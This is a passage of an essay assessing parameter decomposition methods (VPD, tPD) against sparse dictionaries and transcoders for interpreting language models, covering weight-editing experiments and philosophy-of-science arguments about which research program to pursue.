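Supporters of dictionaries expect dictionary entries to split, and they now have a theory of when this happens. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), training stabilizes an entry if switching it off leaves the range of the other entries unchanged. The pair "begins with e" and "elephant" fails this condition, because "elephant" can never be present when "begins with e" is absent. The theory is about dictionaries and implies nothing about weights. The flat count is therefore new by Musgrave's standard, but it doesn't contradict anything in the rival program.

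### Sparsity, accuracy and readable parts

It is hard to compare fairly how many active parts the two methods need, because a transcoder entry covers the whole step from an MLP's input to its output, while a VPD subcomponent belongs to one of the MLP's two matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted active parts in three ways: per matrix or layer, per MLP output, and by the total number of weights in the active parts. They then replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the cross-entropy rose. By all three counts, VPD raised cross-entropy less than ordinary or cross-layer transcoders with the same number of active parts.

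The transcoders had a competent trainer in Bart Bussmann, who handled this comparison and had helped develop the BatchTopK activation function they use. But they were again trained layer by layer, which the team concedes is arguably unfair. They were also trained on 500 million tokens, while VPD was trained on 13 billion.

In an appendix, the team trained the transcoders on VPD's objective, the KL divergence of the final output. When one transcoder has replaced an earlier MLP, a later transcoder can receive either clean activations from the original model or activations that contain the earlier transcoder's errors. The team could also replace only one MLP at a time. They trained transcoders in each of these three ways and tested them in the others. The table gives the rise in cross-entropy for ordinary transcoders and for VPD, with dashes where the paper's discussion gives no range.

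| | Tested with earlier errors | Tested on clean inputs | Tested one layer at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 | – |
| Trained on clean inputs | 2.9 to 3.5 | 0.18 at best | – |
| Trained one layer at a time | 0.56 to 0.99 | – | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Transcoders trained under the conditions of the test match VPD or do better, sometimes by a wide margin, so VPD no longer has an advantage. But these transcoders do very badly under other conditions. A transcoder that had learned what its MLP computes would do about equally well under every condition. The tested transcoders have evidently learned to compensate for one another's errors, although researchers had introduced end-to-end training to tie dictionaries more closely to what the network does.

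VPD's stability is less of an achievement. VPD masks a random selection of the model's matrices at every training step, and the team points out that this covers situations much like those in the table. Nobody trained a transcoder on a random mixture of the three conditions as a control, so we can't tell whether VPD is stable because it decomposes weights or because its training is more varied.

The paper also compares how readable the parts are, using intruder detection. A language model sees several passages on which a part is active and one on which it isn't, and has to find the odd one out. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as locally trained transcoders and better than transcoders trained on the final output, but only after the team ignored every causal importance below 0.1, which improved the scores drastically. The team justifies this cutoff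 by noting that these small importances contribute almost nothing to accuracy, since dropping the subcomponents involved raises the cross-entropy only from 2.94 to 2.95. That is sensible, but a cutoff with such a large effect should be chosen before anyone looks at the scores.

Even without this problem, the result would mostly repeat what transcoders had already shown, since subcomponents are only about as readable as transcoder entries. Korznikov and colleagues had also found that partly random dictionaries score nearly as high for interpretability as ordinary ones, so such scores are weak evidence for either program.

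### Attention that involves several heads

Dictionary researchers have found attention harder to handle than MLPs. Kamath and colleagues extended attribution graphs to attention in 2025, but Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this extension did not split attention into working units that can span several heads. VPD decomposes the query and key matrices the same way as any other weight matrix. Each of these matrices holds the weights for all six heads in a layer, so a single subcomponent can act in all of them.

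The attention score between two tokens then becomes a sum over pairs of subcomponents. For a token $x_t$ and a token $x_{t-\tau}$, which comes $\tau$ positions earlier, the score in head $h$ is, apart from a constant scale,

$$\sum_{c,c'}\,(v_c\cdot x_t)\;\big(u_c^{h\top}R_\tau\,u_{c'}^{h}\big)\;(v_{c'}\cdot x_{t-\tau}).$$

The first factor is what query subcomponent $c$ reads from the current token, and the last is what key subcomponent $c'$ reads from the earlier one. The middle factor contains only weights and $R_\tau$, a fixed rotation that accounts for distance, so researchers can calculate from the weights how strongly a pair interacts at each distance. Whether the interaction raises or lowers the attention score also depends on the signs of the two readings, so the team ran text through the model to find each subcomponent's usual sign. The second layer uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents,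 or 720 pairs.

One pair, query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329, stands out. With these signs included, its middle factor is large at short distances and weak or negative at long ones in several heads. The two subcomponents matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. One head in this layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and interpretability researchers would usually credit such behavior to that head alone. But when the team ablated query subcomponent 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Ablating any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

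The training loss does not include attention patterns, so this result goes well beyond the objective. It is less clear whether anyone predicted it. Braun and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that mechanisms in weight space could extend over several heads, but they cited earlier evidence that networks spread representations this way. They had anticipated what the method could capture, but nobody had predicted this pair. Activation dictionaries gave no reason to expect the result or to rule it out.

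The ablation is the main evidence here. Query subcomponents extend over all heads by construction and the loss doesn't reward them for using fewer, so finding nonzero weights in every head proves little. Besides attending to the previous token, subcomponent 316 works with key subcomponent 119 to direct attention to the last boundary in the text. Subcomponent 119 matters on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Ablating 316 disrupts both behaviors. The team therefore also subtracted only the contribution of 316 and 329 from the attention scores on selected prompts, which destroyed the attention to recent tokens in all the heads involved.

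A smaller finding from the same layer better shows what researchers can do with these parts. Query subcomponent 308 responds strongly to almost any form of "to be" and to similar verbs such as "seems", but it usually matters only after "it", "there" or "here". A query can affect the output only through attention, so Bushnaq and colleagues reasoned that some key subcomponents must respond to those words. From the weights, they identified two, one active on "it" and the other mostly on "there", but also on "here" and "it". The mechanism is crude, because the verb often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The team inferred that these key subcomponents must exist before looking for them, although the inference and the search are both from one paper. The evidence for the mechanism is that the weights match the examples, and it does not include an ablation.

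These are new facts about the network that transcoders had not shown. They seem to me the best support the program gets from the 67M model, though they come from one layer of one small model.

### Six subcomponents or 150?

Given the words "The princess lost", the 67M model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To find out which subcomponents are responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the decomposition fixed and learned new causal importances for this one prediction. This kept six subcomponents when the model only had to predict "her" with everything unimportant removed, and 150 when the prediction also had to withstand random and adversarial masks.

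Four of the six carry the information that the princess is female through the last layer's attention to the position of "lost". The other two respond to "lost" as a verb after which a pronoun is likely. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". For "The prince lost", the team found another circuit of six. When it ran the princess prompt with that circuit, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts the male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

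The next table gives the probability of "her" with each circuit, depending on what happens to the subcomponents outside it.

| Subcomponents outside the circuit | Circuit of 6 | Circuit of 150 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Masked at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Masked by an adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

With the rest of the model removed, both circuits predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does. This alone should make us suspicious, because a circuit that explains why the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586 should not assign it 0.895. The small circuit leaves out the parts that favor other words. When an adversary can choose which of those parts to keep and which to remove, the prediction collapses.

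How much this counts against small circuits depends on what we ask of them. Six subcomponents are sufficient to produce "her", so the result doesn't contradict a researcher who claimed only that. The adversary also has an unfair advantage because, with only one prompt, the team could not make it use the same masks on many passages, as they do when they evaluate VPD. They reduced this advantage by limiting the adversary to subcomponents that already mattered somewhere in the prompt, but some of the 150 may still be in the circuit only to protect against unlikely combinations. The larger circuit isn't fully robust either, since its probability for "her" falls from 0.586 in the original model to 0.443.

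A second case study avoids most of this dispute because it compares the circuit with a direct ablation of the original model. After the text `< u , v`, the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing the subcomponents that write the second layer's attention output at the position of "v" lowered the probability to 0.015. In a circuit of 158 subcomponents for the same prediction, removing them lowered the probability to 0.021 when an adversary controlled the masks, but left it at about 1.000 when everything outside the circuit was absent.

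The close agreement between 0.015 and 0.021 may be partly luck, because an adversary tends to lower the probability anyway. But the figure of 1.000 is wrong as a guide to the original model. A researcher who tested the circuit only by removing everything else would conclude that the second layer's attention doesn't matter for closing the bracket. Supporters of either program can use this new fact about a common way of testing circuits. It doesn't cast doubt on results such as the rhyme experiment of Lindsey and colleagues, who intervened in the original model.

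The team tested only circuits made of VPD's own subcomponents, so their prediction that other researchers' subnetworks would fail in the same way is still untested.

### Do separate runs find the same parts?

If VPD finds a network's real mechanisms, it should find much the same ones on every run. The team trained it five times from different random starts. For each vector in one run, they found the most similar vector in another, then averaged the cosine similarities of these pairs. This average is called the mean maximum cosine similarity. They did the same for transcoders.

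| What the runs have in common | Average best match |
| --- | --- |
| VPD, writing directions $u$ | 0.48 |
| VPD, reading directions $v$ | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents $uv^\top$ | 0.28 |
| VPD, groups of subcomponents | 0.32 |
| Transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| Transcoders trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained layer by layer | 0.61 |

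The values near 0.5 are well above the 0.13 that the team measured for VPD before training, but they flatter the method. A subcomponent is a reading direction together with a writing direction, and the similarity of two subcomponents is the product of the similarities of their directions:

$$\cos(uv^\top,\,u'v'^\top)=\cos(u,u')\,\cos(v,v').$$

If both directions match at about 0.5, the subcomponents match at about 0.25, close to the 0.28 in the table. In the toy model of superposition, by comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues had matched SPD's subcomponents to the known columns with a similarity of 1.000.

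An average of 0.28 could mean that every subcomponent reappears badly distorted, or that about a quarter reappear almost unchanged and the rest not at all. The second would be much better for the program, and a histogram would show which is true. It would also help to know whether the previous-token pair appears in all five runs.

Some disagreement between runs would be harmless, because a rank-50 mechanism can be split into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, and two runs could find the same mechanism but split it differently. If this explained the disagreement, grouping the pieces back together should restore agreement. The groups of subcomponents match at only 0.32, which gives the explanation little support, although the team did not tune its grouping procedure carefully.

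Bushnaq and colleagues say they are uncertain how much emphasis to put on these similarities. They suggest that a network may have no single correct decomposition, and that there might be a whole space of decompositions equally faithful to its computation. This may well be true, since networks can often do the same thing in many ways. But it is hard to reconcile with the same paper's claim that parameter components with the right properties are strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms. The program assumes that the shortest description reveals the mechanisms. If many different descriptions are equally short, each reveals at most one of several ways to divide up the network.

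So far, the suggestion defends the hard core only by accommodation, because nobody has drawn a new prediction from it, though someone could. If all the decompositions are equally good, they should agree on something other than the parts themselves, such as which behaviors can be removed without damaging others. Researchers planning an ablation should then reach the same conclusions from two runs whose subcomponents look different.

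Low agreement between runs does not invalidate the findings about attention. Ablating query subcomponent 316 changes the model's weights in a specific way, and the effect of that change on several heads is a fact about the model, whether or not another run would yield the same change. But low agreement does undermine calling this subcomponent the mechanism for attending to recent tokens, or drawing conclusions from the exact number of parts in a circuit.

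It doesn't favor dictionaries in general either. Transcoders trained on the final output agree slightly less across random starts than VPD's individual directions do, while transcoders trained layer by layer agree much more. The training signal therefore seems to matter a great deal. Different internal computations can produce the same final output, and reconstructing each layer narrows down the possibilities. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues proposed activation-supported parameter decomposition, which decomposes weights and activations together. This gives each internal matrix its own learning signal, so its parts don't have to be inferred only from changes in the final output. If VPD's runs disagree because of the training signal, runs of this method should agree more.

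## Tests by editing the weights

VPD trains its subcomponents so that removing the unimportant ones does no harm, which makes passing such a test accommodation. Rewiring a subcomponent $uv^\top$ tests something else. If we keep its reading direction $v$ but replace its writing direction $u$ with another direction $u'$, the matrix's output on an input $x$ changes by

$$(u'-u)\,(v\cdot x).$$

The losses in APD, SPD and VPD do not depend on how the model behaves after such a change. If researchers choose $u'$ to produce a new behavior and the model then behaves that way, they have confirmed a prediction that training did not ensure.

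Rewiring a subcomponent can have side effects even where ablating it is harmless. Suppose a subcomponent has an activation of 10 on colons that begin an emoticon and 2 on ordinary colons, where a later nonlinearity cancels what it writes. Ablating it on ordinary colons changes nothing, so VPD correctly gives it an importance of 0 there. If we rewire it to write a signal for the letter "o", and the nonlinearity lets that signal through, ordinary colons get a fifth of the boost that emoticon colons get. A clean rewiring therefore requires the read direction $v$ to be selective, while a harmless ablation does not.

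The test is weaker if $u'$ comes from outside the decomposition. The edit then discards $u$, so success shows only that $v$ picks out the right inputs, and a linear probe might also find a direction that does this. If $u'$ is the writing direction of another subcomponent, both $v$ and $u'$ have to be right for the edit to succeed.

In an interview summarized in The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, Sharkey suggested that removing knowledge from a model might be easier with parameter decomposition than with sparse autoencoders, because researchers are already working with the weights. This suggestion is too vague to count as a prediction of any of the results below.

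### Decomposing only what a few inputs use

The most demanding edit used tPD, which Vigouroux and Sharkey introduced in July 2026 to avoid decomposing a whole model. If the usual method is run on only the inputs of interest, ablating a subcomponent can have arbitrary effects on the model's behavior on other text. Activations on such narrow data cover a small part of the space that they cover on general text, and training determines what the subcomponents do only in that part.

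tPD therefore trains on two streams of data at once, the target inputs and general text. It writes each matrix as

$$W'=\sum_i m_i\,u_iv_i^\top+m_\Delta\Big(W-\sum_i u_iv_i^\top\Big),$$

where the $m$'s are masks and the last term is the catch-all component. On target inputs, an adversary can set $m_\Delta$ anywhere between 0 and 1, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without help. On general text, $m_\Delta$ stays at 1. The importance penalty applies to the subcomponents on both streams but never to the catch-all. Training therefore moves any mechanism that only general text uses into the catch-all, and it discourages the remaining subcomponents from interfering with general text.

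In the compressed-computation network, Vigouroux and Sharkey chose three of the 100 inputs as targets and got exactly three pieces of the input matrix. This took about 500 training steps instead of 2,500. They found a limitation in the toy network with a 2 × 2 identity matrix, where tPD with one target input found only the slice of the matrix that this input uses. It recovered the whole matrix only with two or more target inputs.

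They then decomposed the 67M model with only two target prompts, `import numpy as` and `import pandas as`. These begin lines that load popular Python libraries, and programmers nearly always complete them with "np" and "pd". From two random starts, tPD found subcomponents with very similar reading directions, though the writing directions agreed somewhat less in the query and key matrices. Vigouroux and Sharkey call the overall agreement strong and contrast it with the averages of about 0.5 for full decompositions.

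A second check compared separate decompositions of the model for each prompt with a joint decomposition for both. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the separate ones: 18 only in the numpy decomposition, 19 only in the pandas one, and 32 in both.

Neither kind of agreement is part of the training objective, but two short prompts leave the runs little room to differ. If a matrix receives essentially one vector $x$ and a single subcomponent has to reproduce the matrix's effect there, then $u\,(v\cdot x)$ must be close to the part of $Wx$ that matters, which fixes the direction of $u$. The requirement to stay inactive on general text narrows down $v$. Vigouroux and Sharkey compared their runs with an untrained decomposition, but that comparison can't rule out that these constraints produced the agreement. Running tPD twice on a network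 with shuffled weights would be a better control.

The parts also depend on the choice of target inputs. On the same two prompts, VPD's decomposition of this model uses 1,708 subcomponents, and tPD's uses 77. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that tPD can merge subcomponents that always act together, at constant strength, on the target inputs. A tPD subcomponent may therefore combine several mechanisms that a wider choice of inputs would separate.

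### A model that only handles CSS

For a broader target, Vigouroux and Sharkey used CSS code with the comments removed. tPD found 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 for the whole model, and used about 7% of the compute of VPD's decomposition. With only those subcomponents kept, the model's predictions on CSS had a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original model's. On every other language they tried, it was at least 2, and the model tended to predict a single token, such as "the" in English text. tPD trains for something close to the success on CSS, and the failure on other languages is unsurprising in a model that has lost most of its parts.

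Removing CSS and keeping everything else would be a better test. Vigouroux and Sharkey could not delete all 1,638 subcomponents, because many are also used for other text. They looked for ones that are often active on CSS but rarely on general text, and give three examples where deleting a single subcomponent damaged the model's performance on CSS and left its performance on other languages unchanged. One is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. This is a small discovery, because indentation looks much the same in both languages. The lack of side effects is less impressive, because tPD discourages interference with general text and they had selected subcomponents that are rarely active on it.

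A model may also have two mechanisms for the same job. Training then favors keeping one and leaving the other in the catch-all, where nobody will look for it. Vigouroux and Sharkey checked for this by deleting subcomponents both from the full model and from the extracted circuit. If a deletion does much less damage in the full model than in the circuit, something outside the circuit is probably compensating. They found preliminary signs of such backups for CSS but not for the numpy and pandas prompts. Erasing dangerous knowledge from a model would require finding any backups too.

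### Making numpy "pd" and pandas "np"

Vigouroux and Sharkey performed their main edit on a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million weights outside the table that turns tokens into vectors. For the same two prompts, tPD found 248 subcomponents. Some mattered only for numpy, some only for pandas, and some for both. Ablating those specific to one library completely suppressed its abbreviation, with a KL divergence below 0.01 on other sequences. When they trained on only the two prompts, without general text or a catch-all, every ablation had heavy side effects, so the second stream of data is necessary. However, tPD trains for harmless ablation on general text, so the erasure is mostly accommodation.

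Vigouroux and Sharkey selected two pairs of subcomponents, each with one specific to numpy and one specific to pandas. One pair is in an attention value matrix and copies information from the library's name to the last token of the prompt. The other is in the second matrix of the same layer's MLP. They predicted that swapping the writing directions within each pair would swap the abbreviations.

The arithmetic for one pair is simple. On its own prompt, the numpy subcomponent reads a value $a_n$ and writes $a_nu_n$, and the pandas subcomponent reads $a_p$ and writes $a_pu_p$. After the exchange, the numpy subcomponent still reads along $v_n$ but writes along $u_p$, rescaled by $a_p/a_n$. On the numpy prompt it now contributes

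$$a_n\cdot\frac{a_p}{a_n}\,u_p=a_p\,u_p,$$

which is what the pandas subcomponent used to contribute on the pandas prompt.

The edited model completed `import numpy as` with "pd" and `import pandas as` with "np", including in ordinary code. On most tokens of general text, the KL divergence from the original model stayed below 0.1, a looser bound than the one for the erasure. For a model that was undecided between two tokens, a divergence of 0.1 would mean coming to favor one by about 71% to 29%. The predictions also changed little where the original model expected "np" or "pd" in unrelated contexts, so the edit had not swapped the two tokens everywhere.

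This is the program's best editing result. The researchers say they chose the pairs beforehand and, in a footnote, that they tried no others, which rules out selective reporting. However, there is no dated public record of the prediction. The experiment went beyond the training objective and could have failed in several ways. For example, the other 244 subcomponents might have carried enough information about the library to restore the right answer, or the reading directions might have responded to unrelated text.

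This is still a single edit to a three-token sequence the model had memorized. Vigouroux and Sharkey call this a relatively easy target and expect editing knowledge about the world to take more work. They did not compare the swap with fine-tuning or any other editing method, and nobody outside the program seems to have repeated it.

### Surprised faces

Bushnaq and colleagues had made a simpler edit in the VPD paper. They wanted the 67M model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, by predicting "o" after any colon that begins one. The edit couldn't apply to every colon, because most don't begin emoticons.

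They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that are active on the first character of an emoticon and barely active on the same character elsewhere. They picked one and replaced its writing direction with one that promotes "o". If $o$ is the direction that raises the score of this token, the new matrix is

$$W'=W-\Big(u+\alpha\frac{o}{\lVert o\rVert}\Big)v^\top,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent's reading, $v\cdot x$, is negative on emoticons, and the two negatives cancel.

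For comparison, the team used LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small low-rank matrix to add to them. They trained it to predict "o" in the right places and to change the surrounding text as little as possible. With 10 examples, LoRA had a better trade-off between predicting "o" and side effects than the manual edit when the team measured side effects on the 20 tokens on either side, but a worse one when they measured them on the whole dataset. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both measures.

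The researchers say that they used the first interpretable editing technique they tried and that the example is "cherry picked", since they looked for a task with a few subcomponents devoted to it. They took the new writing direction from the model's output matrix, so the edit tests only the reading direction. They also measured success only on the tokens where the chosen subcomponent matters. Emoticons that the subcomponent misses don't count as failures, so the experiment can't show whether the edited model completes every emoticon with "o".

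Even so, a person made this edit by reading labels and changing one vector, without training on examples of the new behavior. This is a reasonable demonstration that the labels are useful, but it adds little evidence for the hard core, because users of dictionary methods also expect to find directions that respond to emoticons.

### Removing German by changing one number

Later in 2026, a Goodfire researcher tried to destroy the 67M model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. The experiment was a hackathon project, and AI agents did most of the detailed work. It used the published VPD decomposition and fine-tuned only the numbers that multiply selected subcomponents. Such training can strengthen, weaken or reverse what the model already does, but can't add anything new.

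The first attempt adjusted 16 subcomponents related to German. The agents had protected only English, because the researcher had forgotten to ask them to protect everything except German. Both this method and LoRA often also ruined French, Spanish and Italian. The researcher then read a language model's labels for the 16 subcomponents. Most described foreign text in general. Only one, for a subcomponent in the last layer's value matrix, mentioned German and no other language.

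Adjusting only that subcomponent worked better. Trained on about four German tokens, it raised the cross-entropy on German to 10.83, the score of a model that gives every token the same probability, and raised it on English by less than 0.1. LoRA needed 32 German tokens to do as well. French and Spanish were almost unharmed, although the training protected only English. A LoRA confined to the same value matrix needed fewer German tokens than one spread over the whole model, but more than four, and it still damaged the other languages. The advantage of adjusting a single number therefore can't come only from knowing which matrix to change.

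Italian suffered, however. Someone who trusted the label would have predicted that all three other languages would survive, but only two did. The researcher had an AI model investigate, which showed that the subcomponent isn't purely German, so the label was wrong. The failed prediction was useful because it revealed something about the subcomponent.

The comparison of four tokens with 32 gives VPD an unfair advantage, and the researcher calls it cheating "in a sense". VPD had already processed 13 billion tokens, some of them German, and the labels came from text on which the subcomponents were active. LoRA had no such help. The fact that French and Spanish were spared is better evidence, because neither method's setup included preserving them. But VPD's frequency penalty favors separating mechanisms that matter on different text, and languages are an especially clear case.

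The best edit reversed the subcomponent's sign instead of removing it. VPD's masks lie between 0 and 1, so training does not test subcomponents with their signs reversed. The edited model also still responds to German, but that response now makes its predictions worse. This is different from erasing the model's knowledge of German, which matters if erasure is the goal.

### Would other methods have predicted the same?

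Knowledge editing, an older line of work, changes particular facts in a model by editing its weights. Vigouroux and Sharkey describe a major class of these methods, including two by Meng and colleagues, as treating MLP matrices like lookup tables. The user specifies a fact and its replacement, and the method computes a change to the matrix. Later versions limit side effects by confining the change to directions that other stored knowledge doesn't use.

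Researchers who use such methods would have expected to be able to exchange "np" and "pd". If $x_n$ and $x_p$ are the vectors that enter a matrix on the numpy and pandas prompts, they could look for a new matrix with

$$W'x_n=Wx_p\qquad\text{and}\qquad W'x_p=Wx_n$$

that otherwise changes as little as possible. This requires no decomposition. It would make a good control for the swap, because if it worked equally well in the same two matrices, the success would say little about whether tPD's subcomponents are mechanisms. What Vigouroux and Sharkey can claim is that tPD found the necessary directions without anyone specifying a fact to change or assuming how the model stores it.

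It is also unsurprising that changing a small part of a model is enough. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), which does not use parameter decomposition, reports experiments on removing hazardous knowledge. Changing relatively few of the responsible model components achieved most of the possible forgetting, although those components were not strictly confined to one place.

Dictionary users had reason to expect such edits too. Lindsey and colleagues had made a model answer "Sacramento" by exchanging entries for Texas and California, although they changed activations on one prompt rather than weights. Dictionaries can also guide changes to the weights. Cao and colleagues cite 2025 work by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that used sparse autoencoder directions for this purpose, and *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses circuits built from transcoders to choose where to edit a model's knowledge.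 The broad outcome of the swap is therefore not new by Musgrave's standard, though neither rival implied that these particular four subcomponents would produce it.

The German experiment did not include a sparse autoencoder, and a commenter asked whether one would have done the same, since it too would have learned from plenty of German text beforehand. The commenter expected VPD to do better but wanted to know by how much. The researcher replied that the test would not be easy because a sparse autoencoder's directions are not weights. One could fix one side of a rank-one LoRA to a dictionary direction, but training the other side would involve far more numbers. One could also add a constant vector to the activations, but it would also act on text without any German in it.

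The reply is right that a sparse autoencoder has no exact equivalent, but closer comparisons than these are possible. Researchers can change a dictionary entry only on inputs where it is active, which avoids the problem with the constant vector. A transcoder trained on the same value matrix would be closer still, because each entry has a reading direction $e$ and a writing direction $d$. For an entry that responds to German, one could set $W'=W-m\,d\,e^\top$ and train only the number $m$. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues) treats LoRA, other fine-tuning and changes to activations as weight updates induced by a control signal, so that researchers can compare them directly. Until someone runs such a comparison, the German result favors parameter decomposition over LoRA when German data are scarce, but not over dictionaries.

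Cao and colleagues have made the closest comparison so far, on one weight matrix in each of three larger models. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output, chose one of the autoencoder's entries as the target, and deleted the weight components that affected it most. Their score divides the change in the target entry by the change in all the others. The table shows the ratio of this score to the score from deleting the same number of random components, so a value of 1 means the choice of components made no difference.

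| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cao and colleagues' own method | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder, rewritten as weight components | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

With several target entries at once, Cao and colleagues' own method scored 11.1 on Qwen 3 8B and VPD scored 0.8. These results are bad for VPD, and they are valuable because they come from outside its team. But the test favors the other two methods, because both learn to reproduce the matrix's output, which is where Cao and colleagues measure the effect of an edit. VPD learns to preserve the model's final output, so one of its subcomponents can write something that later layers ignore, and that would count as a side effect in this score.

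Cao and colleagues also trained VPD themselves, and on the two larger models its components scored no better than about chance on intruder detection. The training had probably gone wrong before the editing began. That is a serious problem for a method that its supporters want to use on large models, but it doesn't show that a good VPD decomposition is bad for editing. To test that, someone could train transcoders on the 67M model, repeat the German edit with both the transcoders and the published decomposition, and compare the damage to French, Spanish and Italian.

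## Why small teams at Apollo Research and Goodfire backed the approach

When Braun and colleagues published APD in January 2025, the evidence for parameter decomposition came from a few toy networks, and the method was brittle even on those. Three of the five authors kept working on it anyway. The tests on a language model and the editing experiments came more than a year later, so they can't have been the reason the three continued.

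### Pursuing a program without accepting it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it to find out what it can do. He argued that scientists should accept whichever tradition has solved the most important problems overall, but may pursue one that is solving problems faster, even if its total is still small. Someone can therefore think dictionaries have the better record and still work on decomposing weights.

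APD's inventors talked like people pursuing a research program. When a reader called APD the most exciting work in the field since sparse autoencoders, the team at Apollo Research agreed, "assuming it can be made more robust and scaled". In episode 41 of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Sharkey whether APD works only if a network has one true decomposition. Sharkey was undecided, and suggested that even the designer's intended explanation of a toy network may only be the shortest one available.

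Laudan's rule for pursuit doesn't cover the January 2025 decision, because a program with a single paper has no rate of progress. At that stage, researchers have to rely on weaker reasons, such as known problems in the rival program, a plan for the next steps, and the few resources needed to try the approach.

### A standard without a deadline

Lakatos also allowed scientists to work on a program that was behind. Paul Feyerabend objected, in the same 1970 volume as Lakatos's essay, that this permission has no time limit. But a limit would end some good programs early. A rule that required scientists to stop after three years without a confirmed prediction would also have ended work on the theory that heat is molecular motion, which went decades without a striking success. If the rule gives them more time, they can use the same argument to continue after six years and after twelve.

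Lakatos replied that he was not giving advice. His standard determines which program is ahead, and scientists may stay with the one that is behind as long as they admit its record in public and don't deceive themselves about the risk. He added that journals may refuse their papers and foundations may refuse them money. This mostly moves the problem to the foundations, which have to decide how long to pay and get no deadline from the standard either.

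The demand for an honest public record has some merit, and parameter decomposition's inventors largely meet it. When they introduced APD, they said it was too sensitive to its settings to use on large language models, and they published VPD's worst results under adversarial masks.

### Ten teams and two programs

Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) offers a different defense of unlikely programs. Kitcher pointed out that the best choice for each individual scientist can be bad for the community. If everyone works on the program that is most likely to succeed, the last few people to join add very little, and nobody is left to find out whether the other program would have worked.

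Suppose ten teams want to find a network's mechanisms, and exactly one of two programs can do it. The chance is 70% that it is activation dictionaries and 30% that it is parameter decomposition. Each team that works on the right program has a 40% chance of success, independently of the others. With $n$ teams on dictionaries, the chance that somebody succeeds is

$$0.7\,(1-0.6^{\,n})+0.3\,(1-0.6^{\,10-n}).$$

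| Teams on dictionaries | Teams on parameter decomposition | Chance that somebody succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 70% |
| 9 | 1 | 81% |
| 8 | 2 | 88% |
| 6 | 4 | 93% |
| 5 | 5 | 92% |

Four of the ten teams should work on the program less likely to be right, even though every team should pick the other program if asked which is right.

Kitcher also argued that ambition can help bring about such a division. If the teams in the successful program share the credit equally and all ten work on dictionaries, each can expect 7% of the credit, while a team that switches alone can expect 12%. A second team would also gain by switching, from 7.7% to 9.6%, but a third would lose. Two self-interested teams would therefore switch to the unlikely program, which is fewer than the ideal four but much better than none.

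The argument depends on diminishing returns. If each team had only a 5% chance, returns would diminish too slowly to justify splitting ten teams, and all ten should work on the likelier program. The two programs also share several premises, for instance that only a few parts are needed at a time. If there is a 40% chance that a shared premise is false and neither program can succeed, the best split between them stays the same, but the chance of success falls from 93% to 56%. That is a reason to put some people on work that doesn't need those premises.

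### From dictionaries to weights

The researchers who moved away from dictionary methods knew them well. Sharkey had worked on sparse autoencoders at the AI safety company Conjecture, according to MATS's profile of Sharkey, and Braun's *About me* page lists work on sparse coding there. Sharkey then co-founded Apollo Research, whose 2023 launch announcement described "two main research bets" in interpretability alongside tests of how models behave. Later that year, Apollo Research said in a hiring notice that Bushnaq and Braun were leading the interpretability work, with Sharkey advising.

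The team first tried to repair dictionaries. Besides Braun's work on end-to-end training, its members and collaborators had modest success correcting the way dictionaries underestimate how strongly concepts are present, and they tried to extend dictionaries to attention. Two August 2024 posts on Sharkey's list show where this work was leading. One reconsidered dictionaries as a form of compression, judged by description length. The other applied a second dictionary to the entries of the first and found that they are not atomic.

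Sharkey told Filan that APD brought together his own list of conceptual and practical problems with sparse autoencoders and an idea of Bushnaq's about what could serve as a foundation for decomposing networks. In the January 2025 announcement, the team argued that working in weight space would let researchers optimize directly for simple mechanisms that together explain the network's behavior. It might also deal with feature splitting, concepts that take up several dimensions, and representations spread over several layers. In the comments, the team added that observations from several areas had suggested that networks combine things linearly in weight space as well as in activation space. A commenter mentioned a paper from one such area, task arithmetic, in which researchers add and subtract the weight changes produced by fine-tuning. The team had not known about the paper.

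These were reasons to try the idea, but they weren't evidence that it worked, since supporters of any new program can promise that it will solve its rival's problems. The team also made its decision before the most important results on dictionaries came out in 2025, both the good (attribution graphs) and the bad (Google DeepMind's tests on harmful requests).

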